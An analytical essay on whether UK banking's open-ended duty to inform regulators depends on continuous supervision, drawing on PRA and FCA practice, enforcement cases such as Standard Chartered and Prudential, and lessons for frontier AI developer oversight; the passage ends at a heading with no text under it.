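# Do open-ended duties to inform a regulator depend on continuous supervision? UK banking and frontier AI

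## The duty, the relationship and the claim that one needs the other

Banks in the United Kingdom answer to two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Both took over in 2013 from a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Each has a rule that a bank must tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know, even if the regulator has not asked for it. This duty is open-ended, or a catch-all, because it is not limited to a fixed list of events.

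It is unclear how a firm can comply with such a vague rule, or how a regulator can enforce it. One answer is that the duty works because of the bank's relationship with its supervisors, the officials who know the bank, meet its managers through the year and write to it about what they want to hear. The question now matters outside banking because governments are deciding what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have to tell them. If the duty depends on the relationship, a legislature that copied the wording into an AI law would gain little unless it also built something like bank supervision.

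### The two rules and the alternative to them

The FCA's version is Principle 11 of the twelve in its *PRIN Principles for Businesses* (2025). It requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators, and to tell the FCA, in an appropriate way, about "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Fundamental Rule 7, in the PRA's *Fundamental Rules*, is almost identical but requires the firm to tell the PRA. Under each rule, a firm must be open and cooperative with all its regulators, including foreign ones with recognised jurisdiction over its business, but must volunteer information only to the authority that wrote the rule. Principle 11 covers a firm's activities anywhere in the world, and its unregulated business too. Because the test is what a regulator would "reasonably" expect, a firm cannot excuse its silence by saying it saw no need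 to report, and an official cannot later insist that the firm should have reported something no sensible regulator would have wanted to know.

The usual alternative to an open-ended duty is a listed trigger, a specific event that a law or rule requires a firm to report. UK firms have many of these too. Under the FCA's notification rules, a firm must tell the FCA immediately if someone calls a meeting to consider winding it up or if another regulator starts investigating it. The PRA has a nearly identical list.

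Parents who leave a child with a babysitter can use either method. They can leave a list telling the sitter to ring if the child has a temperature, if she is sick or if a stranger comes to the door. Or they can tell the sitter to ring about anything they would want to know. Suppose that at bedtime the child says a teacher frightened her. The list doesn't cover that. A sitter with the open instruction probably should ring, but she has to work out what these parents would want, and a sitter who has come every Friday for two years will guess better than one an agency sent that afternoon.

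The rulebooks mix the two methods. The FCA lists matters that compliance with Principle 11 "includes, but is not limited to", such as a new type of product, a material outsourcing contract or a significant failure of systems and controls. The PRA made much the same list a rule in its own right. Some listed triggers are themselves open-ended. Both regulators require immediate notice of any matter that could seriously damage a firm's reputation, which leaves nearly as much to judgement as Principle 11 does.

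Regulators keep an open-ended duty on top of all this because drafters cannot foresee everything. The FCA designed its principles to apply in "new or unforeseen situations" and warns firms that its other rules and guidance do not cover everything the principles require. The duty therefore adds coverage of matters that nobody thought to list, and its effectiveness should be judged on those matters.

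### What supervision is

Much regulation consists of writing rules and punishing people who break them, but supervision involves closer contact with firms. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research group GovAI, defines it by two elements. The first is that officials can obtain non-public information outside any formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at every level. The second is that they have discretion over how to act on what they learn, from giving informal guidance to delaying a product launch or taking formal enforcement action. Wills developed this definition to argue that governments should supervise frontier developers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), supports supervision in any sector only where no other approach can achieve the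 aim, and where the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion. By that standard, an open-ended duty does not justify supervision if fines and published guidance can make the duty work.

A regulator could hold both of Wills's powers and use them on a different company each week. The argument about Principle 11 requires a lasting relationship between regulator and company, and Michael Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* provides two terms for describing one. Supervision is continuous to the extent that information flows often and officials seek it out between scheduled reviews. It is dedicated to the extent that the same staff concentrate on one institution and learn its quirks, usually as a named supervisor, meaning an official or team assigned to one firm and known to it. The PRA's yearly round of meetings and letters with a large bank is an example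 of both.

Whoever drafted the PRA and FCA rulebooks seems to have assumed that firms would be talking to someone they already knew. The PRA tells firms to address written notifications to their "usual supervisory contact", and exempts notices given solely under Fundamental Rule 7 from the normal requirement to be in writing. The FCA accepts oral notice under Principle 11, and expects firms to raise relevant matters early, before making any internal or external commitments. These provisions are some evidence that the duty depends on the relationship, but they do not prove that firms would stop disclosing if they had only a general number to call.

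### The claim in four parts

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, so it has to be assembled from different writers. The argument is that a firm will honour an open-ended duty to inform its regulator only if the two have a continuing relationship that sets expectations, provides a channel, exposes silence, and rewards candour over repeated dealings.

*Setting expectations.* Suppose a supervisor writes to a bank in March asking it to keep a close eye on its loans to commercial landlords, and in June two large landlords miss their payments. The letter sets a firm-specific expectation, which helps the bank predict what the PRA wants to hear. It also changes what the bank owes, since a regulator that has asked about landlords can reasonably expect news of them. Public guidance can do the same for matters common to all firms, but it can hardly cover one bank's loan book.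 However, a bank with a letter naming five concerns may conclude that nobody wants to hear about a sixth, which would turn the open-ended duty into a private list of triggers. Wills counts informal guidance among the things supervisors can offer, but also lists uncertainty among the drawbacks of supervision, because flexible officials can leave a company unsure how to comply.

*Providing a channel.* Managers often have worries that are too vague for a written report. A standing meeting with someone who knows the business makes it easy to mention them. Bennett argues that regular contact, from the board down to business specialists, conveys loosely structured information that standard reports lose.

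*Exposing silence.* A supervisor who reads internal papers and talks to staff may find what the firm withheld. The PRA can send representatives into a firm's premises with or without notice. According to 2013 Handbook guidance in the PRA's *SUP Supervision manual*, unannounced visits would be rare, but the prospect of one should encourage firms to comply at all times. Bennett acknowledges that supervisors cannot read everything, so they depend on the firm's own selection and summaries, and that two colleagues with something to hide can talk privately in person.

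*Rewarding candour.* A firm and its supervisor know that they will deal with each other again next month. According to Wills, companies that are forthcoming can earn lighter oversight. Bennett adds that a firm that seems to be holding back invites a deeper and more expensive investigation. But the same familiarity also encourages regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Bennett thinks most objections to supervision apply more strongly to other kinds of regulation, but he expects supervision to make capture worse. A captured supervisor might welcome a bank's disclosures without acting on them.

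In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) come closest in print to making the whole claim, and they make it about frontier AI. Because regulation of these systems was only beginning, they recommended starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, and pairing them with close oversight by regulators and third parties. They wanted regulators to have access to relevant information and considerable discretion, and thought it might make sense to station some of them permanently in developers' offices. They assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so developers should not be left alone to interpret a vague principle. They also assumed that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules for them.

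Schuett and colleagues make that argument about principles in general, but for reporting duties they prefer something closer to a list. They write that requirements to share information "should likely be quite specific", because governments already have a fair idea which categories to ask for, and because companies guarding their intellectual property have reason to read a vague request narrowly. The two positions are compatible if a list covers what officials know to ask about and a broader duty covers the rest, but Schuett and colleagues do not make that case. They also do not test whether principles fail without oversight. They reason from stated assumptions, and say that anyone who rejects those assumptions may prefer more rules.

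### How strong a claim, and what else could explain the duty

People who link the duty to the relationship could mean one of three things, and each has its own consequence for lawmakers.

On the strongest reading, the relationship is *necessary* because firms will ignore the duty without supervisors. A country without the staff for bank-style supervision should then require firms to report only a list of specified events. A weaker reading is that the relationship only *improves* the duty. Firms would report obvious matters anyway, and supervisors would get them to report the doubtful ones. The duty would then be worth enacting even without supervision, and a partial relationship would still help. The relationship could also *replace* the duty. Officials who can read any document and question any employee may find things out for themselves, and a legal obligation to volunteer information would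 then add little except a ground for punishing anyone who kept quiet.

All of these explanations give supervisors a large role. The rival explanation is ordinary deterrence plus clear instructions, and it has substantial support. A breach of Principle 11 exposes a firm to disciplinary sanctions, and the FCA adds that a breach may call into question whether the firm is still fit to hold its permission to do business. The regulators' conduct rules also bind a bank's senior managers personally, and one of those rules repeats the disclosure duty in nearly the same words. But the deterrent has limits. The FCA has to show that the firm was at fault, and private persons cannot sue for damages over a breach. Knowingly or recklessly giving the FCA materially false information is a criminal offence, but on its face that offence does not cover a firm that says nothing at all.

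Published guidance, the other half of the rival explanation, has recently become more exact. On 1 June 2026 the FCA added new examples of what Principle 11 covers, some with figures attached. They include circumstances that may:

- harm at least 40% of a product's customers;
- lead to compensation of £10 million or more, or of half the firm's annual revenue from the product;
- cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each.

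The change came with a wider reform of customer redress, according to GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification*, a report in the compliance trade press. A firm can apply numerical thresholds like these without a supervisor, but they settle only the cases that somebody anticipated. The FCA still describes its guidance as a set of examples and says it is not comprehensive advice on what to notify.

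### A simple model of the decision to disclose

A little arithmetic helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a firm has discovered something awkward and is deciding whether to tell. It discloses when

q × p × F > c

Here q is the chance that the regulator would consider the matter notifiable, p is the chance that someone discovers the silence, F is the penalty and c is the cost of telling the regulator. A silent firm pays F only if the matter comes to light *and* the regulator decides that the firm should have reported it, so the expected cost of silence is the product of the three terms on the left. Telling the regulator always incurs c, which includes management time, awkward questions and perhaps a postponed product.

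Suppose a bank finds an error in the spreadsheet it uses to estimate losses on one class of loans. The FCA's list of examples includes a significant failure of controls, but it is unclear whether this error is significant. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the pieces interact.

| | Bank without a named supervisor | Bank with a named supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance the matter counts as notifiable | 0.3 | 0.8 |
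| p, chance of discovery | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| F, penalty | £20 million | £20 million |
| c, cost of telling | £1.0 million | £0.7 million |
| q × p × F, expected cost of silence | £0.6 million | £6.4 million |
| What the bank does | Keeps quiet | Tells |

The supervisor has written to the second bank about errors in loan models, which raises q. Visits and document reviews raise p, and being able to phone someone who understands the business lowers c a little. If the first bank had only the higher q, its expected cost of silence would rise to £1.6 million. With only the higher p, it would rise to £2.4 million. Either change would be enough to make the bank speak. The lower c alone would not, because the expected cost of silence would still be £0.6 million and the cost of speaking £0.7 million. With these numbers, a friendly channel has no effect unless expectations or exposure also increase.

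The rival explanation also fits the formula. If the first bank still has no supervisor but the penalty rises to £34 million, it informs the regulator. It also does so if the matter is a likely compensation bill of £12 million, which the 2026 guidance clearly covers, so that q is close to 1. The expected cost is then about £2 million, even with the original penalty and the low chance of discovery. Supervisors, fines and guidance are substitutes here, and the model alone does not support the view that the relationship is necessary.

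The case for necessity has to rest on extreme values of q and p. For an unforeseen matter, q might be 0.1 and p 0.01, and the penalty F would then have to exceed £1 billion to outweigh a £1 million cost of telling. No regulator is likely to impose that. The FCA must show fault, and a firm has a decent defence if there was only one chance in ten that it was wrong to keep quiet. F therefore tends to be small when q is small, so heavier fines cannot easily make up for the absence of expectations. This looks like the best argument for the claim, and it applies much more to novel matters than to routine ones.

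The model considers one decision in isolation, so it omits the value of a good relationship with the regulator in later dealings. One could add that value, V, to the penalty, so that the firm compares q × p × (F + V) with c, though V is hard to quantify. The model also assumes the firm is a single decision-maker. In a real bank, a junior analyst may find the error, a manager may decide what to do about it, and the shareholders may pay the fine, so personal liability could matter more than the size of F suggests. The model further assumes that somebody has noticed the problem and seen that it might interest a regulator. Finally, some people comply because it is the law, without making this comparison at all.

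A supervisor can also change the terms in ways that make disclosure less likely. The letter listing five concerns may lower q for a sixth. An official with power to delay a product raises the cost of telling, and one who trusts the management may stop checking, which lowers p. The model also omits the harm from too much disclosure, although a regulator who receives many trivial notices may miss a serious one. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can produce over-compliance as well as under-compliance, depending on a company's attitude to risk.

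### How the cases bear on it

Large UK banks have both the duty and the relationship, so they can show how the four functions operate but not what would happen without them. Smaller UK firms that owe the same duty but have no named supervisor are a more direct test. If they volunteer awkward matters that no guidance covers, the relationship is not necessary. If they report only what the guidance covers, the rival explanation accounts for most of what the duty achieves. Northern Rock, the mortgage lender that suffered a bank run in September 2007, owed the duty while its relationship with the FSA was weak. US banking has examiners resident in the biggest banks but no rule worded like Principle 11, so it helps test whether a relationship could replace the duty. The public bodies that deal with frontier developers, and the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, show how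 much of such a relationship exists in AI so far.

None of these is a clean experiment. Regulators keep most disclosures confidential, and nobody can count the matters that firms successfully kept to themselves, so the known cases are the ones that came out. Firms without a named supervisor are also smaller than firms with one, and have different things to hide. When a firm did keep quiet, it is useful to establish why. It may have failed to see that the matter was notifiable, expected nobody to find out, or thought the penalty worth risking. A supervisor's letter would help with the first of these and do very little about the last.

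## Large UK banks and their named supervisors

The PRA supervises the largest banks more closely than the other firms it oversees, so if supervisors make the open-ended duty work, the effect should be easiest to see there. *The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach to banking supervision* (2023) is the PRA's own account of how it intends to supervise. The *Final Notice* (2021) in which the PRA explained why it fined Standard Chartered, a global bank based in London, shows the method in use.

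### Ranking the bank

The PRA first assesses how much damage a bank could do to the UK financial system by failing or by running its business unsafely. It scores each firm on the data the firm submits, and supervisors then adjust the score for factors the data doesn't capture. The PRA places each firm in one of four categories. Category 1 firms, such as Standard Chartered, could cause very significant disruption, while a Category 4 firm could cause almost none on its own. The PRA reviews the categories every year and tells each firm which one it is in, as a broad indication of how much contact to expect.

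A bank can infer a little about what the PRA expects to be told from its category, since a Category 1 bank can guess that even a modest error might interest the PRA. But the category mainly determines how much supervision the bank gets, and so how fully the PRA performs all four functions for it.

The PRA also judges how close each bank is to failing, on a scale from stage 1, where the risk is low, to stage 5, where the bank has failed or is winding up. As a bank moves up the scale, supervisors ask for more reports and intervene more. But the PRA does not routinely tell a bank its stage, because disclosure could destabilise a bank already under stress. This makes it harder for a bank to know what it is expected to report. A bank at stage 2 should probably report smaller problems than a bank at stage 1, but it has to infer from supervisors' extra questions that it has moved to stage 2.

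### Who meets whom

The supervisors who deal with the bank day to day form the core of the team. Risk specialists and other technical staff join them for particular reviews, and the PRA's most senior people take part in major judgements. For the largest firms, key decisions go to the Prudential Regulation Committee, which the Governor of the Bank of England chairs.

The PRA wants contact at every level of the bank. The board and individual directors should expect regular dialogue with supervisors, who also meet senior managers and working-level staff to discuss strategy or gather information. The PRA calls its approach "not formulaic" and adjusts how much contact it has according to the bank's size and circumstances.

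In the winter of 2018 to 2019, the PRA was worried about Standard Chartered's dollar liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets the bank had for making dollar payments as they fell due. Supervisors met the bank's treasury team every fortnight to discuss it, and more senior people met every quarter. That was one topic at a worrying time, so it is a poor guide to how often supervisors discuss any given subject with a bank in calmer years.

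These meetings are where banks can pass on awkward news. It helps that they take place at several levels, because the person who knows about a problem is often quite junior. An analyst who has found a wrong number in a spreadsheet will not be at the board's meeting with the PRA, but the analyst's manager may well be at the fortnightly one. Supervisors can also ask a director and a desk head the same question and compare the answers, which makes it a little riskier to keep quiet about a problem.

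### Checking what the bank says

Between meetings, the bank regularly sends its supervisors data, which the PRA checks from time to time by inspecting on site or sending in a third party. Supervisors and specialists also review single areas in depth, such as a trading desk or the bank's method of valuing its assets. They talk to staff, read internal documents and run tests. They compare the bank with its peers and look more closely at anything unusual. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA can also commission a report on the bank from a "skilled person", typically a professional services company. It now does this more than it used to, especially at the most significant firms.

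The PRA also gets information about a bank from its auditors and from other regulators. It expects auditors to tell it about emerging concerns, and by law it must meet the auditors of firms important to financial stability at least once a year. The FCA passes on relevant findings, and foreign regulators exchange information with the PRA in standing groups called supervisory colleges.

These checks can expose a bank that keeps quiet about its bad loans, because the auditor, the data or the next inspection may reveal them. But the PRA says that it is not a fraud regulator and does not design its inspections to uncover all malpractice. Where it trusts a bank's own risk, compliance and audit staff, it may rely on their work. Supervisors are therefore more likely to find a problem that shows up in the accounts than a plan that only a few directors have discussed.

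The PRA asks banks to raise possible concerns early and undertakes in return to respond proportionately, so that trust can grow on both sides. When deciding whether to use its formal powers, it considers how confident supervisors are that the bank will do as they ask without being compelled. A bank with a record of speaking up should therefore be more likely to receive a request instead of an order.

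It is hard to say what that is worth to a bank. The PRA cut its starting figure for Standard Chartered's fine by 5%, or £3.5 million, after weighing several factors, including that the bank had found and fixed its own errors and cooperated fully. But this was credit for good behaviour after a breach, and a bank that speaks up promptly may gain more by avoiding a fine altogether.

### The Periodic Summary Meeting and the letter

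At intervals, the PRA reviews the whole bank in an internal Periodic Summary Meeting, which the bank does not attend. Supervisors discuss the major risks the bank faces, agree a strategy for supervising it, decide what it should put right, and settle their guidance on how much capital and liquidity it needs. Colleagues who do not supervise the bank day to day, including risk specialists and independent advisers, challenge the conclusions. This offers some protection against capture, because a supervisor who has grown too comfortable with the bank's managers has to defend their conclusions to people who don't know those managers. It does not directly make the bank disclose more.

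Afterwards the PRA sends most firms an individual letter setting out the risks that concern it most and the actions it requires. Firms with the lowest potential impact usually get a standard letter for their peer group. The PRA expects the bank to make a particular senior manager responsible for each key risk and action, and to record this in that manager's formal statement of responsibilities. It also tells the board when and how it will check that the bank has done the work. It may even ask how success or failure will affect the manager's pay.

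The letter does more than any other step to set expectations, and the promised checks help reveal when a bank has not reported something. The letter also addresses a weakness in the simple model of disclosure, which treated the bank as a single decision-maker. A manager who is personally responsible for commercial property loans cannot easily claim that telling the PRA about them was someone else's job. But the link to pay could backfire, because a manager whose bonus depends on a risk going away has a reason to report that it has gone even if it hasn't.

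The letter is mainly about what the bank must do. The bank has to infer from it what the PRA wants to be told, but this is usually easy.

### The move to a two-year cycle

In January 2026 the PRA announced that it would move some supervisory activity, including Periodic Summary Meetings, to a two-year cycle. It had switched some firms in earlier years. According to the accountancy firm KPMG (2026), the rest would follow, starting with the largest from 1 March 2026. KPMG says the aims are to reduce the burden on firms and reflect the longer-term nature of supervisors' work.

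The change probably affects the relationship less than it seems to, because the bank never attended the summary meeting. Regular data, working-level meetings and on-site reviews do not depend on that meeting, although the announcement also covers other activity, some of which may become less frequent too. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA outlines supervisory priorities for 2026* (2026), each bank was to get the details from its own supervisory contact, so each still has a named official.

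The letter is a bigger loss. A bank that used to hear every year what worried its supervisors may now be working from a list of concerns that is nearly two years old. The PRA can fill some of the gap with letters to the whole sector. Gerken and Wallis (2026), in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, set out the PRA's priorities for the year and asked chief executives to consider them alongside the feedback from their own bank's last summary meeting. But a sector letter cannot cover what is particular to one bank, and by the second year the individual feedback will be out of date.

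Supervisors can also set a new expectation whenever they need one, without waiting for a scheduled letter. The PRA's requirement that Standard Chartered hold more dollars applied from 25 October 2017, and the first deadline was nine days later. But supervisors depend partly on the bank to know that something has changed.

The change also halves how often people outside the supervisory team formally challenge its view of the bank. If the two-year cycle does harm, it may do so more by reducing these challenges than by making the bank less willing to talk. It is too early to tell, because the largest banks only began to switch in March 2026.

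### What firms think of their supervisors

The PRA surveys firms every year about how it supervises them. For the *Results of the firm feedback survey 2025* (2026), it sent a questionnaire to 814 firms or groups of firms, and 439 (54%) replied. For *The 2024 Firm Feedback Exercise*, it approached 436, and 303 (69%) replied. The 2025 survey was the first to include every credit union. PRA staff also held follow-up meetings with a cross-section of firms.

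In the PRA's *Firm Feedback Survey*, firms rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements bear on two of the four functions. Those on expectations cover whether the PRA has clearly explained the key risks the firm poses and whether the firm knows what specific actions the PRA wants. Those on the channel cover whether the firm has an effective relationship with the PRA and adequate access to the right people there.

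No statement averaged below 3. Firms gave their highest scores to the PRA's explanation of its objectives and expectations and to their relationship with it. They praised supervisory teams as approachable and responsive but were less happy with the rules and policy. FOW (2026), a trade publication, reported that some of the lowest scores were for the PRA's cost-benefit analysis and its effect on the UK's attractiveness to business. Average scores fell slightly from 2024 on most topics, but much of the fall disappears without the credit unions.

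As in earlier years, higher-impact firms were more confident than lower-impact ones that the PRA understood their business models and had explained the risks they faced. This is consistent with closer supervision producing clearer expectations, but the PRA describes the overall difference between firms in Categories 1 and 2 and those in Categories 3 and 4 as small.

This counts slightly against the claim that the duty depends on the supervisory relationship. If far more supervision brings only slightly more clarity, firms may be learning most of what is expected of them from published rules and guidance. However, a small lender with one line of business may need only a brief conversation to learn what a global bank learns from months of meetings. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a named supervisor, because the lower categories include firms with and without one.

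The survey has other limitations. Firms were rating an authority that can fine them, and nearly half did not reply. None of the statements covers whether a firm has ever withheld information, or whether it thinks supervisors would have found out. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether supervisors discover what firms withhold, and little on whether firms benefit from being candid.

The complaints may be more informative than the scores. Firms wanted unambiguous, faster feedback and more notice of supervisors' plans. So some firms were unsure what the PRA wanted even with the existing letters and meetings, and the PRA was about to send the letters less often. It planned to send the next survey in August 2026, with much the same core questions. If large banks become less sure which risks and actions matter to the PRA, the two-year cycle could be one cause.

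### The same shortfall at two banks

An invented example shows the effect a single firm-specific expectation can have. Two banks of the same size, Ashdown and Birling, each hold $10 billion in cash and easily sold dollar assets. If they could no longer borrow from other institutions or exchange other currencies for dollars, each would pay out $100 million a day more than it took in. Each could therefore last 100 days, which bankers call its survival period. The PRA used a measure of this kind for Standard Chartered.

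Both banks then discover that they have mistakenly been counting $2 billion of clients' collateral, which they would have to return. Without it, the figure is $8 billion and the survival period is 80 days.

Ashdown's supervisors told it last autumn to keep its survival period in dollars at 91 days or more, and to report the figure daily. Birling's supervisors have never mentioned dollars, and Birling calculates the figure once a month for its own managers. Both banks comfortably meet the general liquidity rules. This is realistic, since Standard Chartered held an average of $41.1 billion more than its general requirement during the period for which the PRA fined it.

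Ashdown plainly has to tell the PRA, but it is unclear whether Birling does. Birling has missed no target, and 80 days may be plenty for a bank whose supervisors have never worried about its dollars. A sensible regulator might not want to be told.

In the earlier model, q is the chance that the PRA would consider the matter notifiable. It is close to 1 for Ashdown and perhaps 0.1 for Birling. Suppose both face a 0.3 chance of discovery, a £20 million penalty and a £1 million cost of telling. Ashdown's expected cost of silence is about £6 million, so it tells. Birling's is about £0.6 million, so it keeps quiet. This gap comes entirely from one instruction, and in practice it would be wider, because daily reporting also raises the chance that someone notices Ashdown's silence. Daily reporting also makes Ashdown more likely to find the mistake in the first place, whereas in the model both are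 assumed to have found it already.

However, by setting a figure of 91 days, the PRA has in effect written a listed trigger for one bank. A rule requiring Ashdown to report any survival period below 91 days would have produced the same disclosure without an open-ended duty. The open-ended duty adds something when the facts are less certain. Suppose an analyst at Ashdown sees an odd number that might mean $2 billion is missing, and it will take a month to be sure. The bank has not yet established that it is below 91 days, but the PRA made clear in the Standard Chartered notice that it would still expect to be told. It would want to know about the investigation into a material error itself, and the bank can supply the cause and exact size later.

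Now suppose that the problem is in euros, which Ashdown's supervisors have never raised. Ashdown's managers might assume that officials who worry about dollars would want to hear about euros too, in which case the instruction about dollars would also improve disclosure about euros. But they might instead conclude that the PRA has no interest in euros, which is the risk with any list of specific concerns.

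### Two firms that kept quiet

Two fines show that close supervision does not guarantee disclosure. From late 2017 the PRA required Standard Chartered to maintain a 91-day survival period in dollars and to report it daily. On 28 November 2018 staff found a possible error that had overstated the bank's position by around $10 billion. Staff who knew of it attended fortnightly liquidity meetings with supervisors all winter without mentioning it. Colleagues confirmed the error in mid-February, but the bank did not tell the PRA until 1 April 2019. In December 2021 the PRA fined it £46.55 million, reduced from £66.5 million because it settled, for breaching Fundamental Rule 7 and for the weak controls behind this and other errors. In February 2010 the insurer Prudential was negotiating to buy AIA, an Asian insurer, for $35.5 billion. On 12 February its chief executive and another director attended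 their annual strategy meeting with the FSA, where officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital, but the directors did not mention the deal. Prudential told the FSA on 27 February, after the news had leaked to the media. In a *Final Notice* (2013) the FSA fined the group's UK insurance company £16 million under Principle 11, and in a separate notice it fined the parent £14 million under the listing rules.

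A relationship with a supervisor is therefore not enough to make firms disclose. It may still be necessary, but the two firms' reasons for silence matter. At Standard Chartered, according to the PRA, it did not occur to the staff at the meetings to raise the error. The bank had no written policy on when to report a possible error, it wanted to finish a wider review first, and its senior managers did not hear about the problem until after the PRA did. Clear expectations and a regular channel to the PRA had not changed how the bank handled bad news internally.

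Prudential's directors had considered the duty and got it wrong. Their advisers at Credit Suisse had recommended approaching the FSA by 3 February. The directors thought this was premature and feared that the FSA might leak the deal. The FSA accepted that the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, but found that this fear had affected their judgement. In the model's terms, the directors saw a high risk in telling the FSA, and years of dealing with it had not given them enough trust to lower that risk in their eyes.

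Supervisors did not uncover either secret. The PRA had daily data and fortnightly meetings, but still learned of Standard Chartered's error from the bank. The FSA also found that Prudential had made an earlier bid for AIA in 2009 and told the regulator at the time that there was none. The FSA learned the details only in late 2011, during its investigation. New firms can mislead regulators too. In March 2026 the PRA fined The Bank of London and its parent £2 million for failings that included misleading the PRA about their capital, as Regulation Tomorrow's *New Notice in a Nutshell briefing* (2026) records.

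The meetings did make silence harder to defend. The PRA treated Standard Chartered's breach as particularly serious partly because the bank had missed chances to speak at them, and the FSA treated Prudential's silence at the strategy meeting as a failing in its own right. Prudential had argued that Principle 11 was too vague to justify punishing a firm unless guidance or the circumstances made it clear that the regulator needed to know. The FSA replied that the duty to disclose was relevant "in the context of the on-going dialogue and continuous contact" between it and firms. That comes close to official support for the idea that the duty's meaning depends on the relationship. But the FSA also relied on the size of the deal, and a firm can recognise that a $35.5 billion takeover is important without a supervisor's help. Prudential took the case to a tribunal and then withdrew, so no judge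 ruled on the argument.

The Standard Chartered case also contains some evidence that the relationship worked. Between May 2018 and May 2019 the bank found four errors that had made its dollar position look better than it was. It told the PRA about one 14 days after finding it, another a week after finishing its review, and a third within six days. Disclosing the other took four months, although the staff, supervisors and measure were the same. The three fairly prompt disclosures are publicly known only because the PRA investigated the late one.

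## UK firms that owe the duty but have no named supervisor

Principle 11 binds every firm the FCA authorises, but hardly any of them have a named supervisor. *Modernising our supervisory model* (2025), an FCA letter to chief executives, states that the regulator had until then closely supervised the 60 to 70 largest firms, roughly one in 600, and monitored about 38,000 others by theme. The total number of firms has since fallen to around 35,500, according to the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). The FCA has also started giving more firms a dedicated contact, so the proportion is now probably a little higher.

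A small bank without an FCA team may still know its contact at the PRA well. The FCA's consultation paper *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2024) gives a count of about 1,500 firms that answer to both authorities. About 34,000 others, such as financial advisers, mortgage brokers and debt-management companies, answer only to the FCA, so they are a better test of whether the duty depends on a relationship with a supervisor.

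About 720 firms lost their named supervisor after the FCA replaced the FSA in 2013, the FCA disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request. It put them in a "flexible portfolio" under teams that each specialised in a sector. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, such firms could expect supervisors to react to events and look into particular issues or products, but not to run a programme of work on the individual firm.

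### How the FCA oversees them

The FCA still groups firms into portfolios by their main line of business. It studies how each kind of business tends to harm customers or markets, agrees a strategy for the whole market, and looks for individual firms that seem riskier than their peers. The FCA's *Supervision* page lists its sources of information, which include data from firms, trade associations, consumers, other regulators, MPs and whistleblowers. Specialist teams also carry out thematic reviews, which examine one issue across several firms, partly through site visits. A small firm with no supervisor may therefore receive a visit, but the visit concerns the issue under review and may never be repeated.

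These methods can expose a firm that keeps quiet, though less reliably than a team that watches it all year. They do little to reward candour over repeated dealings. In *Our approach to supervision* (2024), the FCA says it expects a firm that realises it has made a mistake to report it and put it right. But a broker that reports one problem in ten years cannot learn from experience how its supervisors take bad news, as a large bank can.

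The channel also differs. According to Wiles's summary in *FCA publishes guidance on notifying the regulators*, firms with two regulators should speak to their usual supervisory contact, while the FCA encourages firms it supervises alone to fill in a standard form. A form suits a firm that has already decided a matter is notifiable, but it is much less useful to one that is unsure and wants to ask somebody. The FCA has a general contact centre, and in its December 2025 letter it invited chief executives to approach the director for their sector, who may have thousands of other firms to consider.

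### Guidance in place of a supervisor's letter

Firms without a supervisor have to work out what the FCA wants to know mainly from chapter 15 of its Supervision manual, and above all from the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*. Besides new products and failures of control, the examples under Principle 11 include:

- starting to sell services in a new country;
- paying an unusual dividend that would materially change the firm's capital;
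- significant failures in overseeing appointed representatives, the businesses that sell under another firm's authorisation.

The numerical thresholds that the FCA added in June 2026 partly substitute for a supervisor's letter, because several of them vary with the firm. One is half of the annual revenue from a product, which is a much larger sum at a bank than at a two-person advice firm. Another new example covers a comparatively high number of complaints. The firm compares the number with its previous return and considers whether the increase points to a recurring or systemic problem.

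Suppose a mortgage broker has 500 customers for one service, which brings in £300,000 a year. It finds that a software fault gave 60 of them the wrong repayment figures, and it may owe them £100,000 in total. The fault affected 12% of the customers, which is below the 40% threshold, and the compensation is less than half the revenue. But if two of those customers could each lose more than £10,000, the broker can tell from the guidance, without an official explaining it, that it should inform the FCA.

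Suppose the broker notices that the estate agent who sends it most of its customers has been coaching them to overstate their income. None of the numbers applies here. The specific rules on reporting fraud cover fraud against the firm, or by its employees against customers, and here the victim would be the lender. The FCA would surely want to know, and a conscientious broker would probably report it, but the broker has to work that out from the general words of Principle 11, without a supervisor who knows the business to consult. An unscrupulous broker could later claim, with some plausibility, that the guidance did not mention it.

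### What the FCA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FCA used to send letters about its concerns to whole portfolios of firms. It has replaced more than 40 of these letters with nine annual reports on its priorities, each for a different market. *Setting priorities*, by the solicitor Allinson (2026), says the consumer investments report describes a sector of over 5,000 firms and 7,000 appointed representatives. Firms now know when to expect the FCA's priorities and where to find them, but they can't learn from a sector-wide report what the FCA thinks of them individually.

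The FCA has also cut the routine data it collects. In 2025/26 it dropped eight returns and made five others annual instead of quarterly, which affected over 90% of firms and saved them an estimated £16 million a year. With fewer returns, the FCA has fewer chances to notice something a firm has not disclosed. But it says that automation and better analysis now help it find problems sooner, so it is unclear whether a firm that withholds information is now less likely to be caught.

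More firms are getting a dedicated contact. The FCA (2025) planned to build relationships with a wider range of the firms that matter most in their markets, and it has since done so in retail banking and wholesale markets. For firms that already have a dedicated team, it is replacing its "always on" programme with work scaled to the risk, a change in the same direction as the PRA's two-year cycle.

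The FCA wants the new contacts to give firms better access and to let them share market intelligence. That mostly improves the channel, and in the earlier model a better channel alone did not change what the bank decided. The contacts may do more if they also tell firms what to watch and check the answers. The FCA is assigning them to influential firms, so most small brokers will see no difference. Fast-growing small firms may see one, because the FCA increased its capacity to oversee new and high-growth firms by 50%.

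### London Capital & Finance

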